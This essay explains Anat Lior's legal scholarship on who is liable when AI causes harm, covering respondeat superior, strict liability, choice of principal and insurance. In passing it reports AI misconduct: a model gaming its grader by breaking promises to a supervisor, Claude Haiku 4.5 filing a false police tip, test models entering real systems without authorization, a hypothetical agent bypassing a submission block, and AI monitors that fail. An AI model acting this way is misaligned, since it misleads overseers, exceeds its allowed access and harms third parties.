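# Anat Lior on liability for AI harm: respondeat superior and insurance

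## Anat Lior and the question of who pays when AI causes harm

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University in Philadelphia, studies who should be liable when an AI system injures someone and what part insurers should play. Lior's two main proposals are that the people who control an AI system should pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful, and that insurers can make such systems safer through the prices and conditions they set. Both build on the ordinary law of accidents, most of which can be introduced with one invented case.

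A grocery store delivers orders with a robot steered by AI software. The robot swerves for no apparent reason and knocks down a woman, breaking her hip. Her hospital bills and months off work cost her $80,000. The store bought the robot from a manufacturer that licensed the steering software from a developer. The developer trained the software on street video from another company. Whom can she sue?

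### The ordinary law of accidents

Her claim falls under tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. She can't recover from the robot, because it owns nothing and no court would treat it as a defendant. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the airline lost, according to Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). In Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* of December 2025, Lior said it was clear that AI cannot be liable and that responsibility has to rest with a human or a legal entity behind it. The woman's possible defendants are therefore the store and three companies.

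The usual claim against any of them is negligence. She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. Judge Learned Hand turned the question of reasonable care into algebra in 1947. A defendant who skips a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. Say the chance of this accident was 1% a year. Then P × L is 1% of $80,000, or $800. If a sensor that would have prevented the collision costs $500 a year, the store was careless to do without it and must pay. If the sensor costs $2,000 a year, the store behaved reasonably and owes nothing, and the woman carries the whole $80,000 herself. (Real cases rarely come with numbers this clean, and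 jurors mostly hear about "reasonable care" and use their judgment.)

Under strict liability, the price of the sensor doesn't matter. The store pays in both cases if the woman shows that its robot caused the injury. Douglas quotes Lior's favored example, also the traditional one, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, a 2026 interview for an insurance trade publication. Someone who keeps a tiger pays if it escapes and bites a neighbor, however good the cage was. Products liability, a separate branch of tort law, would let the woman sue the manufacturer or another seller if a defect in the robot, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, caused her injury.

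If a human courier employed by the store, rather than a robot, had carelessly run into her, the store would have to pay for the courier's mistake even if it had hired and trained the courier impeccably. This is vicarious liability, the liability of one person for a wrong committed by another. The store is liable only if the courier was at fault, but it doesn't have to be at fault itself. For employers, the rule is called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), and it covers wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work.

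That rule is attractive in practice partly because couriers seldom have $80,000. Lawyers call a person who cannot pay damages judgment-proof, because a judgment against them brings the victim nothing. A robot is completely judgment-proof, and a young software company with little cash and no insurance may be nearly so. The woman could prove that such a company was careless and still have to pay her own hospital bills.

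Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people, up to a limit, in return for a regular premium. An insurer that covers a thousand stores, each with a 1% yearly chance of an $80,000 accident, should expect about ten accidents and $800,000 in claims a year, or $800 per store. Most policies also have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. With a $5,000 deductible, the insurer expects to pay $750 per store, and it will set the premium somewhat higher to cover its expenses and leave a profit. Before quoting a price, the insurer looks at how many robots the particular store runs, on which streets, and with what record. It uses this assessment, called underwriting, to decide whether to cover the risk at all, at what price and on what conditions. But the insurer needs to know the 1% figure to calculate the expected claims, and for a new kind of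 machine nobody has the years of claims records from which an insurer would normally work it out.

### Why fault is hard to prove

Suppose the woman sues the developer of the steering software for negligence. The developer is liable only for dangers that a reasonable company in its position would have foreseen, and whether it should have foreseen this one depends largely on how the danger is described. Everyone knows that a delivery robot might hit a pedestrian, but nobody predicted that this software would swerve left when low sun fell on wet pavement. Describing the danger broadly makes every AI accident foreseeable, while describing it narrowly makes almost none foreseeable. Lior made much the same point to Douglas, and complained that "we just don't know where to cross the line." Courts face the same choice in ordinary accident cases, but there they have many earlier accidents to guide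 them.

She also has to tie the swerve to something the developer did wrong. If she discovers that the developer never tested the software in low sun, she still has to show that such a test would have exposed the fault and that the developer could then have fixed it. If a brake had failed, an expert could show the jury the crack. But the steering software is a neural network, a program that calculates with millions of numbers that a training process adjusted automatically, and none of those numbers is a rule about when to turn left. An expert might reproduce the swerve by running the robot's camera footage through the software again. That would be real evidence, but it would not show which gap in the training or testing caused the swerve. Such systems are called "black boxes" because anyone can see their inputs and outputs but nobody can easily explain their workings.

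There are also many possible defendants, which scholars call the "many hands" problem. Those Lior listed to Douglas include the user, the person who wrote the prompt, whoever trained the system on data, the programmer and the distributor. In the robot case, the developer can blame poor video, the video company can blame bad training, and the manufacturer can blame a store manager who put off an update. Each knows more about its own part than the woman does.

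Greater autonomy makes it harder to identify who is liable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, starts from the fact that AI produces outcomes its developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, extend the problem because they often work with little or no human oversight. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a draft email reads it before sending it, but somebody who tells an agent to restock a store may learn only afterwards which suppliers it dealt with and what it agreed to. By then, the agent has made several choices of its own between the instruction and the harm. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, had already described a growing number of injuries for which no direct human party can be named as liable, because the systems are unpredictable.

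Better evidence would not solve every problem, because a developer could do everything a reasonable company would do and still release software that swerves once in a million trips. Hawthorne, a practicing lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, an article about AI agents, whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. In Hand's terms, this is the case of the $2,000 sensor, where the woman loses even if she can prove exactly what happened, because no precaution was worth its cost.

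Strict liability would end arguments about what the developer should have foreseen or tested, but plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. This is easy enough when a robot runs someone over. It is harder when a person harms himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, because his family has to show that the conversations caused him to do it.

American courts have not chosen a liability rule for AI. Lior told the Drexel News Blog that most AI-related tort disputes settle before a judge decides them, so there are few precedents. Douglas mentions a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI figured in the parties' arguments, which found that judges had relied mainly on existing doctrine. That gives some support to people who think the existing rules are adequate. It is weaker evidence about injuries, since AI can come up in an argument about almost anything and accident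 cases tend to settle.

Scholars fall into roughly three camps. Some would treat AI as a product and look for defects. Others prefer negligence, partly because it doesn't hold companies liable if they acted carefully, which they hope will discourage innovation less. Lior belongs to the third camp, which favors strict liability, and admitted to Douglas that it is "not popular right now." Some proposals would also create a statutory safe harbor, which would protect companies from liability if they followed designated guidelines.

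### Lior's career and writings

Before she turned to AI liability, Lior took a double degree in law and business at Reichman University in Herzliya, Israel, and then a master's there with a thesis on cyberbullying and freedom of speech. Her CV on Drexel's site (Lior, 2024) also lists two years as a developer at the software company Amdocs and research work with Aharon Barak, the former head of Israel's Supreme Court. In 2017 she moved to Yale Law School for a second master's, and she wrote her doctorate there from 2018 to 2021.

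Jack Balkin, a Yale professor who writes on technology and constitutional law, supervised the research, which Drexel University describes as covering AI together with tort, insurance and antitrust law. Balkin had argued in 2017 that legal duties around robots belong to the companies that make, sell and operate them, never to the robot, and Lior's work starts from the same premise. In the 2020 article, Lior also thanks Guido Calabresi for comments. Calabresi helped found the economic analysis of accident law, which judges liability rules by whether they keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, and much of Lior's reasoning about incentives is in that tradition.

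After two years of fellowships at Yale, Lior joined Drexel in 2023 and began teaching torts and a course on AI and the law. She is now an associate professor of law, according to Drexel University's *Law Faculty* page as of late November 2026. Many biographies still call her an assistant professor, including Drexel University's *Anat Lior, JSD* page for journalists and the *Prof Anat Lior* page of the Institute for Law and AI, where she is a research affiliate. The faculty page is almost certainly the up-to-date one, since assistant professors are promoted to associate professor.

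Douglas also identifies Lior as a consultant to Relm Insurance. This is relevant because she recommends a larger role for insurers. Her 2024 CV doesn't list the consultancy, so it probably began after the first two of her main insurance articles.

Lior's main writings on liability begin with *AI Entities as AI Agents*, which the Mitchell Hamline Law Review published in 2020, when Lior was a doctoral student. A draft dates from August 2019, according to the reading list for *Who is liable for AI?*, an LSE podcast interview from July 2025. In the article, Lior treats any "AI entity," a neutral term for AI-based machines, robots and algorithms, as a legal agent whose human principal must pay for the harm it does. Two related articles followed, one in 2020 on strict liability and monopoly in the AI industry, and one in 2021 that applies network theory to AI accidents.

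"Insuring AI," published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology in 2022, shifted the focus to insurance as a means of regulation. "Innovating Liability" (2023), in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, is about how tort law, new technology and liability insurance shape one another. In 2024 Lior returned to the role of the courts with "Holding AI Accountable," in the University of Chicago Law Review Online, which is about how far existing tort doctrines can deal with AI harm. "E/Insuring the AI Age" (2025), in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal, is an empirical study of AI liability policies.

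In 2026 Lior wrote mostly for a wider public. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, a Lawfare essay of April 20, Lior (2026) argued for a narrow duty on AI companies to protect or warn people when a user appears dangerous. In a May 26 column for The Conversation, republished by Fortune, Lior (2026) limited the duty to cases where an AI system has flagged the user's behavior and humans have reviewed it. Another column, on October 21, dealt with an AI model that had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. The Lawfare essay presents the duty to warn as an alternative or a complement to the dispute over products liability. Although the proposed duty is a negligence rule, Lior was still defending strict liability to Douglas later that year.

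Lior argues that an AI system cannot itself be held responsible for harm, so the law must identify the person or company behind it. She would hold that person or company strictly liable for now, and she expects negligence to replace strict liability once AI has safety features comparable to seat belts and airbags in cars. She thinks tort law is flexible enough to handle this without an overhaul. She also thinks liability insurance can serve as a softer form of regulation until legislators agree on firmer rules.

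## The 2020 argument for treating AI as an agent and its principal as strictly liable

Courts often decide how to treat a new technology by asking what it resembles, and the comparison usually determines the liability rule. If a delivery robot hits a woman and breaks her hip, she has to prove a defect if the court treats the robot like a toaster, but only that it hit her if the court treats it like a tiger. In the 2020 article, Lior compares the robot to an employee of whoever controls it.

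### How Lior chooses an analogy

Lior's method comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. It starts from judgments about particular cases and a general principle that seems to explain them. When the two clash, one must be revised, and the process repeats until they fit together. A court can test an analogy the same way, "up" against the principles behind it and "down" against other cases. Lior illustrates this with the early internet. In 1999 a federal appeals court compared using another company's trademark in a website's hidden tags to putting a misleading billboard beside a highway. A year later a federal court in New York doubted that the highway comparison suited such tags.

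Lior accepts that resemblance alone can't settle the matter, because everything resembles everything else in some respect, so someone must first decide what the liability rule is for. Her purposes are to get victims paid and to give the people who control AI a reason to prevent accidents. Those purposes already favor making the person in control pay, so her choice of analogy is unsurprising. She repeats the standard complaint about this kind of reasoning, that it is like drawing a target around an arrow already stuck in the wall. She answers that lawyers can't do without analogies and that critics of analogy have offered nothing better. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, and a reader who doesn't share her purposes has little reason to accept the result.

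### The analogies she rejects

The most serious alternative to treating AI as an agent is treating it as a product, since a robot is obviously a product. The victim then has to prove one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked axle. Copying software introduces few errors, and most AI entities that hurt people were running as designed. A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so the victim would have to show what a safer neural network would have looked like. The third kind is a missing warning or instruction about a foreseeable risk. Lior points out that a company can meet this duty cheaply with a long list of warnings, and that some risks are not foreseeable at the time of sale.

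These reasons show that product claims are hard to win, not that a robot isn't a product. Her other reasons, that people grow attached to robots and that products are traditionally predictable pieces of hardware, are weak. In any case, she would also let a victim who can prove a defect bring a product claim.

Liability for an animal depends on its kind. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable for harm that comes from tigers' natural dangerousness. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner had reason to know that this particular dog was dangerous, a rule lawyers call "one free bite." Lior objects that nobody could sort AI entities into wild and tame ones, apart from easy cases such as autonomous weapons. She also objects that animals have their own needs and desires, whereas people build AI entities for a purpose. She thinks the distinction between tigers and dogs adds little because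 both rules tend toward strict liability, but it would matter a great deal to the woman, the first victim. If nobody knew that the robot swerved in low sun, she would have to prove negligence under the dog rule.

The comparison with slaves has two main sources. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in 2010 that people should build and own robots as slaves, meaning servants that nobody mistakes for persons. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo drew on the Roman *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could run a business while the master's liability stayed limited. Lior replies that agency law serves the same purpose without using a word that the public, especially in America, would reject. She is plainly right about the word, but the *peculium*'s cap on the owner's losses is a real legal difference from agency law, even if an owner can get something similar by running the robot through a limited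 company.

Other writers would treat AI entities as persons of some kind. The modest version compares them to children, whose parents are liable if they knew of a dangerous habit and supervised carelessly. Lior objects that children are expected to grow into responsible adults and that it is usually obvious who their parents are. The ambitious version would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would themselves be liable for the damage they caused. A European Parliament report suggested this as a possible future status. More than 150 experts protested, and the European Commission left the proposal out of its April 2018 AI strategy. Lior considers the idea premature and thinks giving machines obligations would probably lead to giving them rights.

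Two 2026 articles also reject personhood for AI. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that attributing an AI system's conduct to people through agency achieves the practical aims of personhood proposals. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), calls personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan also observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, while AI sometimes acts with no identifiable human in that role. This is a difficulty for Lior too, because her scheme needs an identifiable principal to hold liable.

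The remaining analogies concern the industry, and their supporters want less liability. Congress protected vaccine makers in 1986 by limiting lawsuits and creating a fund for people injured by vaccines. By Lior's account, the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor favor similar protection for self-driving cars, since even an imperfect one would be safer than a human driver. Lior replies that a fund pays victims but removes the maker's reason to keep improving its product. (A fund that charged each maker according to its accident record would restore some of that reason.) She adds that developers of self-driving cars have already had a grace period under lenient state rules that began in 2011.

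The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane is more than eighteen years old. Lior mistakenly describes it as giving manufacturers eighteen years of immunity so that the industry could survive. The mistake doesn't hurt her conclusion, because the Act never exempted new planes and so is an even worse precedent for exempting new AI.

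### The triangle

Lior claims that the property and personhood analogies all reduce to agency. In each, something causes harm it can't pay for, so the victim turns to the human who is its owner, keeper, master or parent. Each analogy therefore involves a triangle of principal, judgment-proof agent and victim. She concludes that courts might as well apply agency law directly.

The reduction works for the question of who pays. It leaves out when they pay, which is usually what the parties are fighting about.

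| What the court is dealing with | Who pays | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Maker or seller | The victim proves a defect |
| A wild animal | Keeper | The animal's natural dangerousness causes harm |
| A dog | Owner | It causes harm after the owner had reason to know it was dangerous |
| A child | Parent | The parent knew of a dangerous habit and supervised carelessly |
| An employee | Employer | The employee commits a wrong within the job |
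| An AI entity, under Lior's rule | Principal | The AI entity causes harm |

The last row doesn't follow from the triangle. It needs an argument of its own.

### From agency to strict liability

Lior's argument is mostly about incentives. The victim can do nothing to protect herself from a robot she has never seen before, and the robot can't pay. The principal can choose a better robot, train it, watch it, buy insurance, or use it less. Lior therefore calls the principal the best "pressure point."

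Strict liability, unlike negligence, gives the grocery store a reason to use its robots less. Suppose the store earns $10 on each robot trip after ordinary expenses. Even with every worthwhile precaution, one trip in 10,000 injures somebody, at an average cost of $120,000, so each trip causes $12 of expected harm. At 50,000 trips a year, the store earns $500,000 and its neighbors lose $600,000. Under a negligence rule, the store owes them nothing because it was careful on every trip, so it keeps sending robots. A court could in theory ask whether the store should have made so many trips, but courts rarely look beyond the care a defendant took.

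Under strict liability, the store pays the $600,000 and loses $100,000 for the year. It will stop delivering, make only the trips that earn more than $12, or charge customers more. If customers will pay at least $2 more per delivery, the deliveries were worth their cost, and the neighbors no longer subsidize them. This is the activity-level argument, for which Lior cites the economist Steven Shavell. It is the strongest part of her case, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to employees.

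An employer is ordinarily liable only for what an employee does within the scope of employment. If a store's courier borrows the van on a Sunday to visit a friend and hits a cyclist, the courier is normally liable and the store is not. Lior drops this limit for AI. In her terms, a human servant's life has an "agent share" and an "autonomous share," but an AI entity is on duty from the moment someone switches it on until someone switches it off. She was writing mainly about narrow systems, each built for a particular task. A general-purpose model that drafts contracts in the morning and books flights in the afternoon no longer has a single purpose, but it still has no off-duty time.

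Lior argues that an AI entity won't betray its principal for personal gain because it has no interests of its own. The danger she sees is "excessive loyalty," in which the AI takes bizarre or extreme measures to complete its task. One of her sources describes humanoid robots that were told to touch the left ear with the right hand and mostly tried to move the hand through the head. Similarly, a delivery robot might cut through a playground to arrive on time, and the store could not escape liability by saying it never wanted the robot to do so.

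*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time after learning from synthetic documents that its automated grader rewarded finishing the task, compared with 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that follows its grader against its developer's wishes is not excessively loyal to the developer, so Lior's rule would be better based on the principal's control than on the AI entity's lack of other interests.

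### Can a program be an agent?

The most direct legal objection is in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of agency law by the American Law Institute. Judges often follow it, though it doesn't bind them. Under comment e to section 1.04, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent." Under the same comment, programs are at present instruments of the people who use them, and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument.

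Lior relies on the words "at present." She argues that software has changed since 2006 and that an AI entity is no longer only an instrument, so the Institute should amend the comment. That argument misses a deeper difficulty, which is that the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. A more capable program is still not a person and does not agree to anything. Lior notes that agency can also arise by operation of law, without a written contract, and she concedes that consent is a problematic idea for AI. Her position is easier to defend as a proposal to apply some of agency's consequences to AI than as a claim that AI already fits the definition.

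Lior's analogy to respondeat superior fits worst on the question of fault, which matters most to a defendant. Respondeat superior requires a wrong by the employee. If the courier was walking carefully, slipped on invisible ice and knocked the woman over, the courier did nothing wrong and the store owes nothing. Lior quotes a case in which the court limited the master's liability to that of the servant, but her summary of the doctrine requires only that the agent was doing an authorized task. Under her rule, the store pays for the robot's swerve whether or not the swerve was careless, so her rule is considerably stricter than the doctrine she borrows.

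Holding stores to a stricter rule for robots than for human couriers could push them toward the more dangerous option. Suppose a robot causes $12 of expected harm per trip and a human courier causes $15, of which $5 comes from carelessness and $10 from bad luck. The store would be liable for only $5 with the courier under the ordinary rule, but for all $12 with the robot under Lior's, so it would prefer the courier even though the courier causes more harm. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the store strictly liable for both, or by holding it liable for the robot only when a human who moved the same way would have been careless.

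The second option is close to the approach of Lior's former supervisor. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also compare AI programs to agents and hold the people behind them responsible. Because programs lack intentions, Ayres and Balkin want courts to apply objective standards of conduct. The standard might be negligence, strict liability or the very high care that a trustee owes, depending on the task, but nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a program. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, they would hold its designers liable if they were negligent in designing and training it, and they compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product. Since the agency analogy can lead to different liability rules, there is good reason to doubt that it produces Lior's.

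### Should the rule cover every use of AI?

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Bathaee opposed blanket strict liability. He argued that it makes sense only if developers can predict the harm well enough to adjust the program or buy adequate insurance, which black-box systems often make impossible. Large companies might accept the risk anyway, but new entrants would stay out of the market. He preferred a sliding scale based on how the AI is used. A person who uses AI as an adviser would face the ordinary legal tests, someone who lets it act on its own would be liable for negligence in testing or deploying it, and strict liability might be appropriate in the most dangerous settings.

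Lior answers first that the line between dangerous and ordinary uses is unclear, because a black box can fail and harm other people in either setting. She also answers that the risk of discouraging useful AI exists everywhere, so it can't justify a gentler rule in one place only. The first answer has some force, but the second is weaker because the same discouragement is easier to justify where the expected injuries are worse. She could have argued instead that strict liability adjusts to the risk, since the principal of a program that seldom hurts anyone will seldom have to pay damages. But that adjustment wouldn't protect a small company from a single enormous claim that it could not foresee or insure against.

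### Does "agent" promise too much?

Cheong's *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, objects to the word "agent". People who hear software called their agent may expect it to owe them what a human agent would, above all undivided loyalty. But the companies that train, host and adapt an AI agent all shape its behavior before the user types anything. In the paper's invented example, an AI literary agent steers an author toward publishers that have partnerships with its provider. The author gets a worse deal even though the program has no selfish motive.

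Lior anticipated part of this objection. She wrote that AI entities don't fit an agent's duties of loyalty, and took this as evidence that the strict liability behind the analogy matters more than a perfect fit. But she also thought there was no conflict of interest for those duties to control, and the literary agent example shows how the provider can create one. The objection is a good reason to keep the word "agent" out of anything a customer reads, but it does little to weaken her rule for accidents, since the woman with the broken hip never relied on the robot's loyalty.

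*Agents Aren't Agents* is closer to Lior's position on liability than it suggests. It presents her as wanting to limit what providers pay for unforeseeable harm, which is nearly the opposite of her view. It calls respondeat superior a poor fit because courts judge the scope of employment by human failings and private motives. It then concludes that the natural course is to treat every deviation by an AI system as within scope and hold the provider fully responsible. Lior had reached the same conclusion about scope in 2020.

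### Primary liability and the insurance problem

When a courier injures someone through carelessness, the courier is primarily liable and the store is vicariously liable. The victim can sue either, and a store that pays may be able to recover the money from the courier. A robot can't be liable, so Lior says the principal is technically "not vicariously liable but rather primarily liable." The victim gets the same money, but the principal can't recover it from the robot.

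Lior then cites Howard Bennett's textbook on agency, which says a principal can insure against vicarious liability but not against "primary liability engendered by acts of an agent attributed to the principal." If that covers AI, her rule puts the loss on principals partly because they can insure it, but also classifies it as a loss they can't insure. Lior says only that the two concepts should work differently for AI. The conflict can probably be resolved. Ordinary liability policies, such as car insurance, cover the policyholder's own carelessness, so Bennett's statement can't apply to all primary liability. It may concern deliberate wrongs, such as fraud, which courts treat as the principal's own. But the article doesn't make that argument, and an insurer looking for a reason not to pay could quote the passage.

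### What remains without the analogy

Lior concedes that legislators or courts could adopt strict liability without the agency analogy, and that some people would find this "clearer" and "less fanciful." In the conclusion she defends strict liability even for readers who reject the analogy. She keeps the analogy because judges aren't experts in AI and need familiar language to reason with. That is a modest benefit, and the analogy creates all the problems over consent, fault and loyalty. The activity-level argument doesn't depend on it. The analogy does provide a test for choosing the defendant, by directing attention to whoever controls the AI entity.

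Lior doesn't expect the agency analogy to last forever. If AI entities no longer exist to serve people, or become intelligent enough to deserve rights and obligations, they will stop being agents in her sense. If they can also answer for their own damages, personhood becomes a serious option again. She expects the analogy to become "localized" first, much as "information superhighway" may still suit email but not the whole internet. Strict liability could end sooner, if negligence replaces it as she now expects. A very safe robot with no money and no rights would then still be an agent, but its principal would be liable only for negligence.

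## Deciding which person or company is liable

Lior's rule makes the principal pay, so a court has to decide who the principal is. In her 2020 article, Lior lists the owner, operator, designer, trainer, programmer and user as candidates. After the grocery robot breaks the woman's hip, the store, the manufacturer and the software developer would each want the court to name one of the others as the principal.

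### Who sent it, or who controls it?

Lior considers two tests for identifying the principal. Under the task test, which she takes from Israel's Agency Law of 1965, the principal is whoever sent the AI entity on its task. The principal is liable for anything the task reasonably required, and for urgent, unforeseen acts that protected the principal's interests. Under the control test, which she takes from the American Restatement, the principal is whoever was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the AI entity. The tests give different results if the robot rolls off its charger at night, with no order to deliver, and hits somebody. There is no principal under the task test because nobody sent the robot out, but there is still one under the control test because somebody could control it.

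Lior prefers the control test. She argues that an AI entity is in a constant state of "being an agent," more like a servant than someone hired for one errand. The control test also identifies the "pressure point" on which her argument about incentives depends. She expects choosing the liable party to cost no more than deciding a negligence claim, because there are only a few candidates.

A legislature could settle this by making, say, the manufacturer the principal in every case. Lior opposes a fixed rule because control varies from case to case, so the rule would sometimes put the loss on a company that could have done little to prevent it. But if courts decide case by case, companies must choose how much risk to take before they know who will be liable. In the earlier example, each robot trip earned the store $10 and caused $12 of expected harm, so a store that had to pay for all the harm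 would make fewer trips. If the store thinks a court would choose it only half the time, it expects to pay $6 a trip and keeps sending robots. The developer, expecting to pay the other $6, might add that to its fee, which would bring the store's expected cost back to $12. That would correct the store's incentive only if the two companies make similar guesses about what a court will do.

Lior expects courts to find control mostly with the designer, programmer, trainer or manufacturer early in a technology's life, and more often with the operator or owner as its use spreads.

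### Joint principals and hackers

If several people control an AI entity, Lior would hold them jointly and severally liable. The woman could then collect her whole $80,000 from either the store or the developer, and whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other. If the developer was bankrupt, the store would bear the entire loss.

That is good for victims, but the authorities Lior cites don't establish it. The provisions she quotes from the Louisiana and French civil codes make joint principals fully liable to their agent but don't cover strangers the agent injures. Ordinary tort law would be a better source, though many American states have restricted joint and several liability.

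When a hacker takes over a robot, Lior treats the hacker as the principal for that occasion. Victims will rarely find the hacker, so she would turn next to the designer, programmer or manufacturer, because an owner can do little to prevent hacking. That seems right when the hacker exploits a hidden flaw in the software, but wrong when a store never changed its robot's factory password. Lior says her short discussion of hacking isn't exhaustive, and a court applying the control test could treat the two cases differently.

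### The mall robot and the hiring algorithm

Lior works through two examples. In the first, based on a 2016 accident at a California shopping center, a security robot runs over a small child. She assumes that the mall owns and operates the robot and chooses its route, so the mall is the principal. She would also hold the designer or programmer liable if they already knew about the malfunction and hadn't updated the software, which the mall couldn't have repaired itself.

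It is odd that this fact should matter, since the programmer was also the only one who could repair the software in the original version. The difference is that the programmer now knows about the danger and does nothing, which is ordinary carelessness. The child's parents would still have a simple claim against the mall, but the dispute between the mall and the programmer would be very like a negligence case, with all its documents and expert witnesses, so Lior's prediction about costs looks optimistic.

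In the second example, a tech company uses a hiring algorithm that belongs to someone else. The company helps choose the qualities the algorithm should look for, the algorithm favors one segment of the population, and the company hires accordingly. Lior would make the company the sole principal even though it could not have predicted the discrimination, because it decided to follow the recommendations. If the designer had built in the criteria, she sees a better case for sharing liability. (She treats the discrimination as a tort, although employment statutes would govern most such claims in the United States.)

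Lior points to Xerox, which chose not to follow discriminatory results from its own hiring software. A company that can reject a recommendation has a good deal of control over the outcome. If an AI agent screens the applications and sends out the rejections by itself, the company has no chance to review those decisions first.

### Who controls a rented agent?

A store that uses an AI agent today often rents it. The developer trains the model, runs it on its own servers, and can change it or cut off access. The store writes the instructions and decides which accounts the agent may use. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls developers the "shadow principals" of such agents and describes their influence over the agents' actions as persistent and extensive but also hidden and incomplete. Three months earlier, Stocker and Lehr (2025) used the same term in *Principal-Agent Dynamics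 and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* for a wider group that included platform providers and advertisers.

Lee argues that current agency law can't deal properly with shadow principals and should be adapted to do so. Lior's version already does part of this, since she allows an agent to have several principals and doesn't ask who formally appointed it. Her prediction that control will pass to operators is harder to defend. A developer that hosts its model has the same control over it however many customers it has. The prediction is more plausible for models that customers can download, modify and run on their own computers, because the developer can't monitor those models or switch them off.

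In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents will work on AI. His doubts about incentives concern rewarding and punishing the AI agent itself. A fine wouldn't deter software that doesn't value money, and software that did value its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user. This objection doesn't apply to Lior's proposal, because she wants to give incentives to people and companies.

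Kolt's doubts about monitoring are more of a problem for Lior. AI agents can act faster than people can follow and in ways nobody expected, and AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor. If nobody can monitor an agent well, a test based partly on monitoring may not identify anyone as responsible. Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability under agency law "by failing to control the AI programs they operate." Courts could prevent that by asking who was able to control the agent, whether or not they tried. Lior's basic formulation is based on the ability to control the agent, but her factors also include actual involvement and supervision, which she should drop or give little weight.

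Kolt would allocate liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and to pay for it. Courts would look at who had the safety test results and who could change the agent's design or operation. This is close to the control test, except that it also considers ability to pay. That would help victims get compensated, but it could also make a rich developer pay for harm that a small customer was better placed to prevent.

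### The false police tip

In July 2026, during a test at Anthropic, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, Fortune reported in October. Suppose it had instead led detectives to arrest an innocent man. Anthropic is the obvious principal under the control test, because it developed the model and put it to work. Anthropic might escape liability under the task test, because it is hard to see how the company's test of the model could reasonably have required a false tip. Lior's rule would help the man a lot, since a defamation claim would generally require him to prove some degree of fault.

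Suppose a podcast company had deployed the same model to research old murders. The podcast company chose the task, gave the model access to the web, and could have insisted on approving every form before the model submitted it. Anthropic shaped the model's tendency to submit things nobody asked for. Both had control over what went wrong, and Lior would probably call them joint principals. If the podcast company had blocked form submissions and the model found a way around the block, the case against Anthropic would be much stronger. If Anthropic had supplied an approval step and the podcast company had switched it off, the podcast company would bear most of the responsibility.

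Companies can share control of an AI system even when a developer is testing its own models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and the models got into real systems without authorization. If both companies could have cut the connection, joint liability would let the owners of those systems collect damages without first proving which company was at fault for the misunderstanding.

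### The 2024 essay on existing tort law

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that existing tort doctrines are flexible enough to handle AI. She starts with foreseeability and divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which the AI pursues goals other than those people gave it. She thinks misuse and malfunctions give courts little trouble. For alignment failures, she would have courts describe the danger broadly. She argues that companies know such failures happen and sell AI anyway, so they shouldn't escape liability because nobody foresaw the particular failure. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on AI agents and negligence law, likewise argues that a novel or obscure chain of events shouldn't excuse a developer.

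This is a sensible answer to companies that plead ignorance of their own products. But if it is enough to foresee that an AI might somehow pursue the wrong goal, every alignment failure is foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement no longer limits liability. A plaintiff suing for negligence would still have to prove carelessness.

Lior also wants to revive market share liability, which California's Supreme Court adopted in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. The injuries appeared years later, when many of the women could no longer tell which company had made the pills, so each manufacturer could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 30% of sales would pay $300,000 of a $1 million loss. Lior suggests similar treatment for AI harms that stay hidden for years, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing. The comparison is weak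 because courts have mostly confined the doctrine to DES, whose manufacturers sold essentially the same drug, while two companies' AI models can respond very differently to the same request. Good records would also usually show which model was involved.

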